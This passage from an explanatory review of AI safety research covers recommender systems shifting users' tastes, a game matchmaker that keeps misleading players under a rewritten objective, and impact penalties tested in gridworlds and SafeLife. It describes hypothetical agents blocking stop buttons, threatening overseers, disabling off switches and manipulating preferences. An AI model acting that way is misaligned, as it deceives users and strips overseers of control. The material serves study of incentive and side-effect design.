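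Accurate prediction is therefore enough to cause drift. A recommender that predicts well shows each user the same topic more often, and users grow fonder of whatever they see. This also explains the late failure of context swapping, which made the networks more accurate. The change in users' tastes is a side effect, like the damage to the flowers under the delivery robot's wheels, but it grows as the recommender gets better at its job.

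Real people may not respond like this. Someone who sees only sport may get bored with it, but the simulated users never do.

### Penalising the shift instead

Carroll and colleagues take the opposite approach. They want designers to predict how a new recommender would change its users, decide whether the change is acceptable, and train the recommender to avoid changes that may be unacceptable. To do this, designers must estimate people's tastes, which can't be observed directly, and how those tastes would respond to a system that hasn't been deployed yet.

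The researchers start from records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users picked. A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's present preferences. An assumed rule of choice then converts these preferences into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. They train the network on the actual picks, so it has to infer preferences, and a pattern of change in them, that would explain those picks.

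To test a new recommender, the researchers use the trained network to simulate the user. The recommender offers a list, the network estimates the user's preferences and simulates a pick, and the researchers add both to the history before the next round. They repeat this many times to forecast how the user's preferences would change.

The researchers then compare the forecast with two sets of "safe" preferences. The simpler set is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because people change their minds anyway. The other is meant to capture natural change. Ideally, it would be the preferences of someone who could see all available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers substitute the preferences a user would develop with a random recommender.

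The measure of distance is

D = Σ E[value of the picks by actual preferences − value of the same picks by safe preferences],

where the sum runs over time. If a recommender has taught people to love things that they would otherwise have disliked, the first value is high, the second is low and D is large. In training, the researchers added up three scores with equal weight: the value of the picks by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences and by their natural preferences.

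### What the penalty achieved

All the experiments used simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt preferences that were convenient given what they expected to see, a model the researchers adapted from economics. At two points on the circle, users chose more consistently, which made them easier to satisfy. The researchers included these points so that a recommender would have something to gain from shifting users' preferences.

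A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove nearly everyone to one region of the circle. A myopic recommender, which maximised only immediate engagement, pushed people the same way but less strongly. With random recommendations, people stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other point.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
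|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users' original preferences would have given their own choices a slightly negative value. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which a business might not consider slight. The penalised recommenders were also trained to maximise the sum, so a higher sum mainly shows that training worked. The better evidence is that users' preferences visibly stayed closer to both baselines.

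Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. The penalised long-term recommender still scored 15.52 when it was trained entirely on the learned model of users and then tested on the "real" simulated ones. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. Under it, the unpenalised long-term recommender scored +2.05 by natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. The penalised recommender still correctly ranked above the unpenalised one, but a designer who looked only at the +2.05 would have thought the unpenalised system harmless.

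Like the fine for trampling flowers, the penalty leaves a control incentive, here on users' tastes. The added scores are based on the items users actually pick, which depend on their current preferences. If a user would have discovered opera without the recommender's influence, their opera picks will still score badly by their initial preferences, so the recommender gains by keeping them away from opera. The researchers acknowledge that blindly optimising closeness to initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people as they are. They combine several measures to reduce this effect, and acknowledge that any list of safe shifts, including natural ones, will leave out some harmless changes.

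A path-specific score avoids this problem by filling in both the user's response and the standard for judging it, so the recommender gains nothing from preserving old tastes. But the score also doesn't penalize the recommender for changing tastes by accident.

### Does unintended influence count as an incentive?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which objects to treating such changes as mere accidents, describes a person at each moment by a reward function, which represents how their current preferences, beliefs and emotions lead them to judge events. The natural evolution of these reward functions is the distribution they would follow if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if

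P(evolution | π*) ≠ P(evolution | doing nothing) for every optimal policy π*.

Unlike a control incentive, this doesn't require the agent's expected score to depend on the change. It is close to an impact incentive, but it compares distributions instead of individual cases.

The paper illustrates the difference with an objective that rewards an agent only for the entropy, or unpredictability, of its actions. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the optimal policy acts at random. Suppose that random actions change what people want. The agent's score doesn't depend on this change, so the agent has no control incentive. But an agent trained successfully on this objective will still change what people want, and by the broader definition the objective gives it an incentive to do so.

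The random news feed is almost exactly this case. It changes users' interests compared with showing no articles, so an objective that rewards randomness creates an incentive to influence them. But if we use the baseline from the 2022 experiments, in which natural change means change under a random recommender, the same feed has no influence, even though another group of researchers treats the change it causes as a sign of instability.

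A recommender with a path-specific objective passes an audit for control incentives but fails one that uses the broader definition. The narrower audit identifies where more capable systems will do more harm, because an agent that benefits from changing people can be expected to get better at it. This is a good reason to worry about control incentives first, but a weaker reason to stop there, since drift in the simulated feed also increases with accuracy when the recommender has nothing to gain from it.

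The broad check, by contrast, flags too many systems, including nearly every recommender that has any effect on its users, as well as tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change. It also needs a clear definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a feed that has to show something. It seems best to use the broad check to find systems to examine, and the narrow one to find out why they affect people and whether removing an incentive would help.

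### Whether real beliefs are stable

Whether a path-specific recommender is safe depends on whether people's beliefs and tastes are stable. Farquhar and colleagues suppose that political beliefs are stable, since most people can think for themselves, but they also describe how this assumption could fail. If the content that most interests someone with a particular outlook also radicalises them, choosing content only to interest them will still make them more radical.

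Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that gives some reason for doubt. Gordon Pennycook and others found that seeing a false news story even once makes people more likely to believe it, and that repetition adds to the effect. The story needs to be only slightly plausible, though repetition doesn't make people more likely to believe an absurd claim, such as that the world is a perfect cube. In another experiment, Lisa Fazio and others found that repetition made people more likely to believe false trivia even when they were able to recognise it as false. So mere exposure, which is the mechanism in the simulation, does affect beliefs about particular facts.

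A person's broader outlook may not move as easily, and the cited evidence that feeds move it is weaker. Seth Flaxman and Sharad Goel studied 50,000 internet users in the United States and found that those who relied more on social media and search engines met more opposing views, but were also further apart ideologically. This is only a correlation, so the feeds may have pushed people apart, or people who were already far apart may have used them more.

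Neither kind of study measures how much the ordering of a feed shifts people's attitudes, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The most direct test is to randomly assign people to differently ordered feeds and compare their attitudes some months later. A small difference would show only that attitudes withstand those two feeds for that long. It would be weak evidence about a more accurate recommender, and an average difference near zero could hide large individual shifts in opposite directions.

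Some beliefs and tastes are also likely to be more stable than others. A feed that easily changes which songs someone likes or whether they believe a rumour may hardly affect a lifelong party allegiance. A designer would have to establish stability separately for each kind of belief or taste that matters.

### What the designer has to supply in each case

If the relevant tastes are stable, removing the control incentive is enough. It has to be removed from every process that shapes the recommender, including any selection among versions, which is where it entered the simulated feed. A path-specific score does this without anyone having to say which tastes are good, and it leaves users free to change their minds. Krueger and colleagues give this freedom as a reason to remove an incentive rather than reward a system for keeping preferences as they are, since good arguments and evidence also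 change people's minds.

If the tastes are unstable, the designer has to limit the influence itself. This requires a forecast of how people will change, a baseline, and a view about which departures from the baseline are acceptable. No formula can supply that view. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives two examples with the same numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but after a system shows him some, he wants more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. In each case, the first intervention scores −100 by the person's original preferences, and later ones score 100 by the new preferences. A system that adds up these scores over three or more steps will intervene in both cases. Many people would approve in Diana's case and object in Bob's, so the difference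 must lie in something the scores don't measure.

Judging everything by the original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. The same paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants badly to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, but living as a poet makes him hate being one. The assistant has profoundly changed him by doing what he originally wanted. Shortening the horizon can also make things worse, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait that earns a click now but loses the reader's trust later.

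Strict non-influence would rule out all of these changes. The paper considers an objective that maximises people's satisfaction on condition that their preferences evolve just as they would have without the system. In most of its examples, only doing nothing meets this condition. The paper also proposes a more permissive rule, which allows influence if the policy is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule would still forbid the system from getting Diana off the couch, because Diana objects when she is tired.

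## A game that sells items: when removing the incentive changes nothing

The path-specific score worked in the simulated news feed partly because the researchers could calculate from the simulation's equations what a user with unchanged interests would have clicked on. A company with real customers has to estimate this from data, and the data may not be enough to do so. When it isn't, an agent can have no control incentive on a variable and still behave exactly as a manipulator would.

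In 2020 Carey and colleagues considered a recommender that gets more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They saw little anyone could do about the effect of content on opinions, so they proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions, so that changed opinions would not affect its score. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a game in which changing the reward this way can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

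### A matchmaker and two swords

The game makes money by selling weapons, and a matchmaking agent picks each new player's first opponent. The agent can choose a much stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, blames the opponent's weapon and buys one too. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this kind of matchmaking.

An agent rewarded for sales has a control incentive on the player's ranking of the weapons. To remove it, the designer rewrites the objective so that the agent scores each match by what the player would have spent if their ranking had stayed the same, everything else being equal.

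The designer still has to say what "everything else" includes. Armstrong and Gorman compare this to a partial derivative, which is meaningless until we know what other variables are held fixed. Here, the match also affects the player's skill, because someone who loses to a weapon starts learning to use it. The rewritten objective replaces the new ranking with the old one but keeps any skill the player gained from the match.

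In the harmless version, the game sells a plain longsword and a flashy sword covered in flames and sparkles. They are equally good in a fight, and the player knows this at first. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the flashy sword costs 20. A player who loses to a longsword still rates the swords equally and buys the cheaper one. A player who loses to the flashy sword overrates it and pays 20. Either way, the player learns the same thing about fighting with swords.

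To score the flashy match, the agent needs to know what a player with sword skill and the original ranking would buy. The longsword match produces many such players, so the agent has seen that they spend 5. Both matches therefore score 5, and the agent gains nothing by misleading anyone.

Misleading new players also loses the agent nothing, so an agent that broke the tie at random would still mislead half of them. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledge that such methods often leave a bad policy available and remove only part of the incentive to choose it.

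### The mace

Suppose the game replaces the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace, also priced at 20 and no better than the longsword. A player who loses to the mace still overrates it, but also learns to fight with a mace instead of a sword, so the match changes both the player's ranking of the weapons and their skill.

The agent must now predict what a player with mace skill and the original ranking would buy, but it has never seen such a player. Every player who encountered the mace both gained mace skill and changed their ranking, while players who encountered the longsword did neither.

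Two predictors fit all the data. According to one, the player's ranking decides the purchase. According to the other, it is the player's skill.

| Match | Skill | Ranking | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword opponent | sword | original | 5 | 5 |
| Mace opponent, as it really happens | mace | inflated | 20 | 20 |
| Mace opponent, as the objective scores it | mace | original | 5 | 20 |

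The predictors disagree only in the last row, which never happens but which the agent has to use. If the agent gives the skill predictor a weight of p, the mace match scores

(1 − p) × 5 + p × 20 = 5 + 15p.

The longsword match scores 5 whatever p is, so the mace match scores higher for any p above zero. The agent sends newcomers to the mace opponent, just as it did before the designer rewrote its objective.

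An ordinary learning method can produce a positive weight. Suppose the agent predicts spending as 5 + a × (mace skill) + b × (inflated ranking), where each variable is 0 or 1. The data determine only that a + b = 15, and the mace match scores 5 + a. Many methods tend to produce small coefficients. One that minimises a² + b² sets both a and b to 7.5, so the mace match scores 12.5.

Extra costs can protect the player a little. If arranging a mace match cost the company 1, perhaps because mace players are scarce, p would have to exceed 1/15, or about 7%.

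### Mutual information

Armstrong and Gorman trace the failure to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In the sword version, ranking and skill have no mutual information because the skill is the same after either match. In the mace version, if the two matches are equally common, ranking and skill share one bit, the most that two yes-or-no variables can share. Skill can then serve as a proxy for ranking in every situation the agent has met.

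Armstrong and Gorman expect the same problem whenever the protected variable shares information with a variable that the objective does not hold fixed. Suppose the agent can't observe the ranking at all. Manipulative matches still change the player's skill in typical ways, so the agent learns to associate those changes with high spending. If the designer then supplies the ranking, fixed at its original value, the association may weaken, but there is no general reason for it to disappear. This is an argument about typical cases, and they did not test it on a trained system.

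More data of the same kind won't distinguish the ranking predictor from the skill predictor. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a similar problem, in which a predictor that stores every recorded event in a giant table can match the record perfectly while ignoring the agent's actions. Learning systems usually avoid such predictors by preferring compact ones, and random exploration also helps. Neither remedy works here, because the ranking and skill predictors are equally compact and choosing opponents at random still produces only the same two kinds of player.

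The designer needs players whose skill and ranking have changed separately. A practice mode could teach players to use the mace without their first losing to an opponent who uses it. If they then bought the longsword, the skill predictor would be wrong. Because this experiment is possible, the matchmaker's problem is easier than the one with the robot and the wind, where no experiment could determine the path-specific score.

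Waiting for exceptions to turn up is riskier. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace because it looks good, without noticing how powerful the weapons are. Suppose that of 1,000 players who meet the mace, only 10 keep their original ranking. Six are artists who pay 20 each, and the other four pay 5 each. An agent that relies on these 10 players predicts average spending of 14 and matches everyone with the mace.

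The figure is misleading because people who keep their ranking after such a defeat are unusual. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Armstrong's April 2021 follow-up, explains that the original argument assumed an "evidential" counterfactual, which looks at cases where the ranking happens to be the original one. A "causal" counterfactual would instead intervene to set everyone's ranking to the original. If ranking decides what the other 994 players buy, the average is then (6 × 20 + 994 × 5) / 1,000 = 5.09, which is far below 14 but still above 5. If the six artists would have bought the longsword after a longsword match, the agent gains a legitimate 0.09 per player from showing everyone the mace, and 990 people are left with a false belief that doesn't affect its score.

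### Is the changed ranking only a side effect?

Tom Everitt replied to Armstrong and Gorman that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it, especially if the variable is statistically related to the agent's utility. He defended the concept as a way to identify instrumental goals, which is why his 2021 paper with colleagues had added "instrumental" to the term. Controlling a variable can be a subgoal only if the diagram admits a control incentive on it.

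A related definition of intention leads to the same conclusion. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The rewritten objective has no such path through the new ranking, so the matchmaker does not intend to change what players think of the mace.

Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than that of a side effect, because such an agent can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Suppose the game adds an opponent with a jewelled axe priced at 50, and players who lose to this opponent overrate the axe enough to buy it. An agent that predicts purchases from skill will expect 50 and switch to that opponent. This matchmaker keeps moving to whichever opponent distorts rankings most profitably, whereas the delivery robot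 had no reason to look for more flowers to trample.

Everitt is right about what the definition covers, but Armstrong's point matters more to someone checking a system before release. Side effects are usually less worrying because the agent doesn't optimise them. Here the agent does optimise the ranking in practice, through a variable that moves with it. The impact incentive that Carey later defined covers this case. If the baseline is the longsword match and the agent gives any weight to skill, every optimal policy changes the ranking. However, the definition would also apply to a harmless by-product, so the designer would still have to find out that the changed ranking brings in the money.

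### Direct and indirect incentives

Holtman prefers to say that such constructions suppress an incentive, since other incentives to influence the same thing may remain. His agents learn a model of the world, plan in a version of it that the designer has edited, and carry out the chosen action in the real world. In one design, the edited model leaves out the stop button's effect on the agent. The agent keeps running after a press in this model, so it has no direct incentive to block the button.

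But the agent may still have an indirect incentive to block the button. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. People are more likely to give in if they can't reach the button, so the agent gains by blocking it first. The incentive disappears if the overseers would always get to the button in time. His earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), notes a similar limit to compensating terms: they don't cancel reasons to press or disable the button that come from the normal reward. Those reasons can be outweighed if interfering uses up resources, much as the cost of arranging a mace match outweighed the incentive there.

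Another of Holtman's agents has an input terminal through which people can send it a better reward function. Its edited model makes future signals irrelevant to its score, but the agent could still take the terminal apart and make paperclips from the metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying the agent with scrap metal closer by.

Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a variable if its expected utility would stay the same however that variable behaved. This is stricter than the indifference used so far, because it also excludes indirect effects. The rewritten matchmaker is indifferent to the new ranking even in this sense, since nothing in its score depends on the ranking. But it still has an incentive to increase predicted sales through the player's skill, and the actions that do this also inflate the ranking.

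The designer could also hold the skill at its original value. The predictor would then receive the same inputs for both matches and give them the same score, so the agent would gain nothing from the mace. In a comment on the game, Holtman observed that continuing in this way steadily weakens the agent's ability to increase sales, and that it would be simpler to pick opponents with a random number generator.

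He also objected that Armstrong and Gorman's diagram lets the match affect purchases only through ranking and skill. A winning opponent might, for example, steal everything the player owns and force them to buy replacements. This objection makes even the sword version less secure. If the predictor can use the opponent's weapon directly, then "players who meet the flashy sword spend 20" fits the data perfectly, and the agent can mislead players without relying on the path through skill.

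### Cats and pandas

Holtman gave an example in which the rewritten objective does help. A recommender lines up five posts, each suggested at the end of the one before, and the user leaves as soon as they ignore a suggestion. The user clicks on a suggested cat post 50% of the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but doing so changes their preferences, and they then click on every later panda post.

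With five cat posts, the expected number of clicks is 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. With five panda posts, it is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, because everyone who clicks once clicks five times. The rewritten objective scores the panda posts as if the user's opinion never changed, which gives 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66.

| Posts | Clicks in fact | Clicks as the rewritten objective scores them |
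|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.0 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas, while the rewritten one shows cats and gets about one fewer click per user. Holtman describes this as a kind of short-sightedness, since the agent would get more clicks if it did more to change users' opinions. The reply to his comment was mainly in agreement.

The recommender has the same gap in its data as the matchmaker. To score the second panda post, it needs data on users who clicked on one panda post without being won over, and no such users exist. The designer can make it use data on first posts instead. Carey and colleagues suggested either assuming that each post has no effect on the response to the next, or training the predictor on users who saw only one post each. Holtman replied that the assumption is false in practice, and that training only on those users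 discards so much data that recommendations may become much worse.

If the predictor can see which posts a user has already clicked on, the click history can replace opinion just as skill replaced ranking. Let p be the weight on a predictor that expects anyone with a panda click to keep clicking. The panda posts then score about 0.66 + 1.34p, which exceeds the cat posts' 0.97 once p is above 0.23. The cat posts stay ahead when the error is smaller because they are more popular with users whose opinions haven't changed. The longsword has no such lead over the mace, so even the slightest error puts the mace ahead.

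Holtman adds that a real platform rarely has an accurate model of one person's original opinions. It has to pool clicks from many similar users, which makes it hard to separate what people thought before seeing the posts from what they thought afterwards.

### What the matchmaker needs

Where the fault lies depends on what makes players buy the mace. If their ranking does, the agent's prediction about the unseen player is wrong and the learning has failed. Holtman lists this kind of failure, where an incorrect model makes a harmful action look best, separately from bad incentives. But the designer also chose an objective that depends on a prediction the data couldn't support, so a better learning algorithm alone wouldn't be enough.

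If skill makes players buy, the prediction is right. In that case the ranking never affected sales, so even the original matchmaker had no control incentive on it. The inflated ranking is a side effect, and the property the designer chose to prevent it doesn't cover side effects.

The causal diagram is at worst incomplete. A diagram with one arrow from the match to the purchase can make the same predictions as one that shows skill separately. Drawing skill as its own variable is useful because it shows the designer what the objective leaves unconstrained.

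Armstrong and Gorman point out that the problem doesn't arise if the protected variable is a random future event, as in Armstrong's early work on indifference, because nothing the agent does now carries information about it. But a match that changes a player's opinion of a mace changes other things too. The designer therefore needs evidence about how the protected variable affects the score when everything that usually changes with it stays fixed. The harmless action also needs a large enough advantage that a small error can't change the agent's choice.

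If the company cares whether players end up with false beliefs, it has to measure and limit the influence itself. It can compare players' rankings after the agent's matches with their rankings after randomly chosen matches. It should also check whether the rewritten agent picks different opponents from the old one. A message after each match telling the player that the mace is no better than the longsword could correct the false belief. It could also produce the missing data on players who have learned to use the mace but don't overrate it.

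## Breaking a vase: penalising change itself

The game company could protect its players only by measuring how far their rankings moved and limiting that movement. Researchers developed the same approach for a simpler threat, in which a robot is rewarded only for reaching the other side of a room and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot breaks the vase but gains nothing from breaking it, so there is no control incentive for the designer to remove.

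A fine for broken vases would help, but the room also contains a lamp, a laptop and a sleeping cat, and nobody can write a fine for everything. An impact penalty charges the agent for change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. The deviation measure d gives the distance between s_{t+1} and the baseline state s′_{t+1}, and the weight β sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

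The weight is supposed to separate intended effects from side effects. Suppose the penalty for breaking something is 5 points. A robot will walk round a vase if the detour loses it only 1 point in time. A cooking robot that gets 50 points for an omelette will still break the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty. A strict rule against irreversible actions would have protected the vase but also ruled out the omelette, even if people wanted it. However, the penalty is the same whether or not people intended the breakage. If breaking a vase were the only way to get 50 points, the robot would break it too.

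### Saving a vase from a conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can turn a sensible penalty into a harmful one. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two conveyor belts, simplified here to make the scores easy to calculate.

A vase on the first belt will fall off the end and break at step 5 of a 20-step episode. The agent earns 50 for taking it off the belt. It can then leave the vase on the floor or put it straight back, which delays the fall by one step. On the second belt, a dish of sushi is moving towards a customer, who will eat it at step 5. The agent can remove the dish but earns nothing for touching it. With the first two baselines below, the agent loses 4 for every step at which the current state and the baseline state differ in whether the vase is broken or the sushi has been eaten.

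The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. The vase was intact at the start, so saving it incurs no penalty. But the sushi was uneaten at the start, so if the customer eats it, the agent receives a penalty of 4 on each of the remaining 16 steps, or 64 in total. The agent avoids this penalty by taking the customer's food away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

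The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But the vase would have broken, so if the agent saves it, the intact vase counts as a deviation for 16 steps, and the score is 50 − 64 = −14. If the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back, the two worlds differ for only one step, and the score is 46. This is called offsetting. Lowering the penalty weight doesn't prevent it. At a penalty of 1 per step, keeping the vase safe scores 34 and putting it back scores 49.

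*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Suppose each action that changes what will happen to the vase or the dish incurs a one-time penalty of 4. The agent then scores 46 for saving the vase. Putting the vase back would be a second change and lower the score to 42, so the agent leaves it on the floor.

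| Baseline | Ignore the vase | Save the vase | Save it, then put it back | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting state | −64 | 50 | −10 | −64 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | −14 | 46 | 0 | −64 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 46 | 42 | 0 | −4 |

The stepwise calculation has to look ahead. Just after the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still intact, so a comparison at that moment shows no damage. A comparison when the vase breaks a few steps later shows no difference either, because it would have broken then even if the agent had done nothing more. The designer therefore has to predict what would happen after the action and after a moment's inaction, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues call these predictions inaction rollouts.

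Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better default, but it applies only to driving, and they found it hard to define such a default for tasks in general.

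Undoing one's own work is sometimes right, but the stepwise baseline that protects the rescued vase also discourages ordinary tidying up. A robot that opens a door to fetch a parcel should usually close it again. The baseline penalises the robot once for opening the door and again for closing it, so the robot leaves the door open.

### Measuring how much has changed

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. R is 1 if the agent is already in y, 0 if it can never get there, and γ^N if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t).

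This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by counting all the states that the agent has put out of reach:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of possible states. The sum compares the reachability of each state from the baseline with its reachability from the actual state and ignores increases.

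Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change, so it has four possible states: both vases intact, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. With the discount set to 1, all four are reachable while both vases are intact. After the agent breaks the left vase, only two remain reachable, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, only one remains reachable, and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

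Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under that function if it took action a in state s and then pursued the function as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

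R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent waits. If it walks through the vase, they are worth 4 and 9. The total change is 6 + 1 = 7 and the denominator is 20, so with a weight λ of 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23.

The auxiliary goals needn't include the one that people care about. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal usually correlates with the ability to achieve others. Spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs something it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often still be able to pursue the right one after its designers correct its reward.

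AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage agents from evading shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve more if it hides, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also impede desirable changes.

Here, too, the calculation has to account for later steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it now has little advantage over waiting one step first, so Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of only 1. If they compare disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor γ = 0.996 used in their experiments.

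### The gridworld experiments

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds with only a few objects. Krakovna and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and repeated this 20 times. They scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the harmful one.

On both belts, a badly designed penalty scored much worse than no penalty. On the sushi belt, the agent earned 50 for reaching a goal and could get there just as quickly without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure both scored 0, because the agent took the food away. With either inaction baseline, both scored close to 1. On the vase belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while relative reachability with discounting and the inaction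 baseline scored 0.

Relative reachability without discounting didn't lead to offsetting. The agent could have put the vase back at any time, so lifting it made no state unreachable and incurred no penalty. A third environment tested the deviation measure. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route wedged the box in a corner. Unreachability failed with every baseline, while the other two measures scored close to 1.

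For each penalty in each environment, the researchers chose the weight that gave the best performance by a standard hidden from the agent. A designer who doesn't know in advance which side effects matter can't tune the weight this way, so the results show what each penalty can do under favourable conditions.

Turner and colleagues removed one feature of AUP at a time and ran the variants in five gridworlds. The agent should avoid a different behaviour in each: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. All the agents had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead, except the agent with no penalty and the version that learned by trial and error.

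| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, learned by trial and error | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
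| AUP, decreases only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The failures on the vase and the pallet match the calculations for the two belts. Turner and colleagues think that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised increases in reachability, so the comparison doesn't show that measuring goals works better than measuring states.

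The two groups got different results with the off switch. In Turner's experiment, the agent using AUP with a starting-state baseline disabled it. Krakovna's agents with starting-state penalties left it alone, and she and her colleagues suggest this was probably because disabling it was irreversible. Even in a tiny environment, the result depends on implementation details as well as on the named design choices.

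### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which becomes impossible in a large environment. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test, SafeLife, in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), and wrote that measures such as AUP needed further research before they could be applied to large environments that change by themselves.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It can disturb a moving pattern by approaching it, and a small disturbance may spread. The reward doesn't depend on green cells, so damage to them is a side effect. The benchmark measures this damage by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have ended up if the agent had never acted.

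Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this world. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to summarise each view of the grid as a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain from any position. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

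The comparison agent was trained on the task reward alone with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Three tasks involved building patterns of grey cells in marked areas, and the fourth involved removing red cells.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
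| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A third agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, it kept side effects low and often did better than AUP, though it usually earned less reward. The starting-state penalty failed again when new cells appeared at random, as the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

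Surprisingly, one random goal was enough, and Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what they had seen in the gridworlds. They suspect the penalty may also have helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards. If so, some of the benefit came from better training and would not necessarily carry over to an agent that had already learned its task.

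The agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. The weight also had to stay within a narrow range. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Overseers in place of random goals

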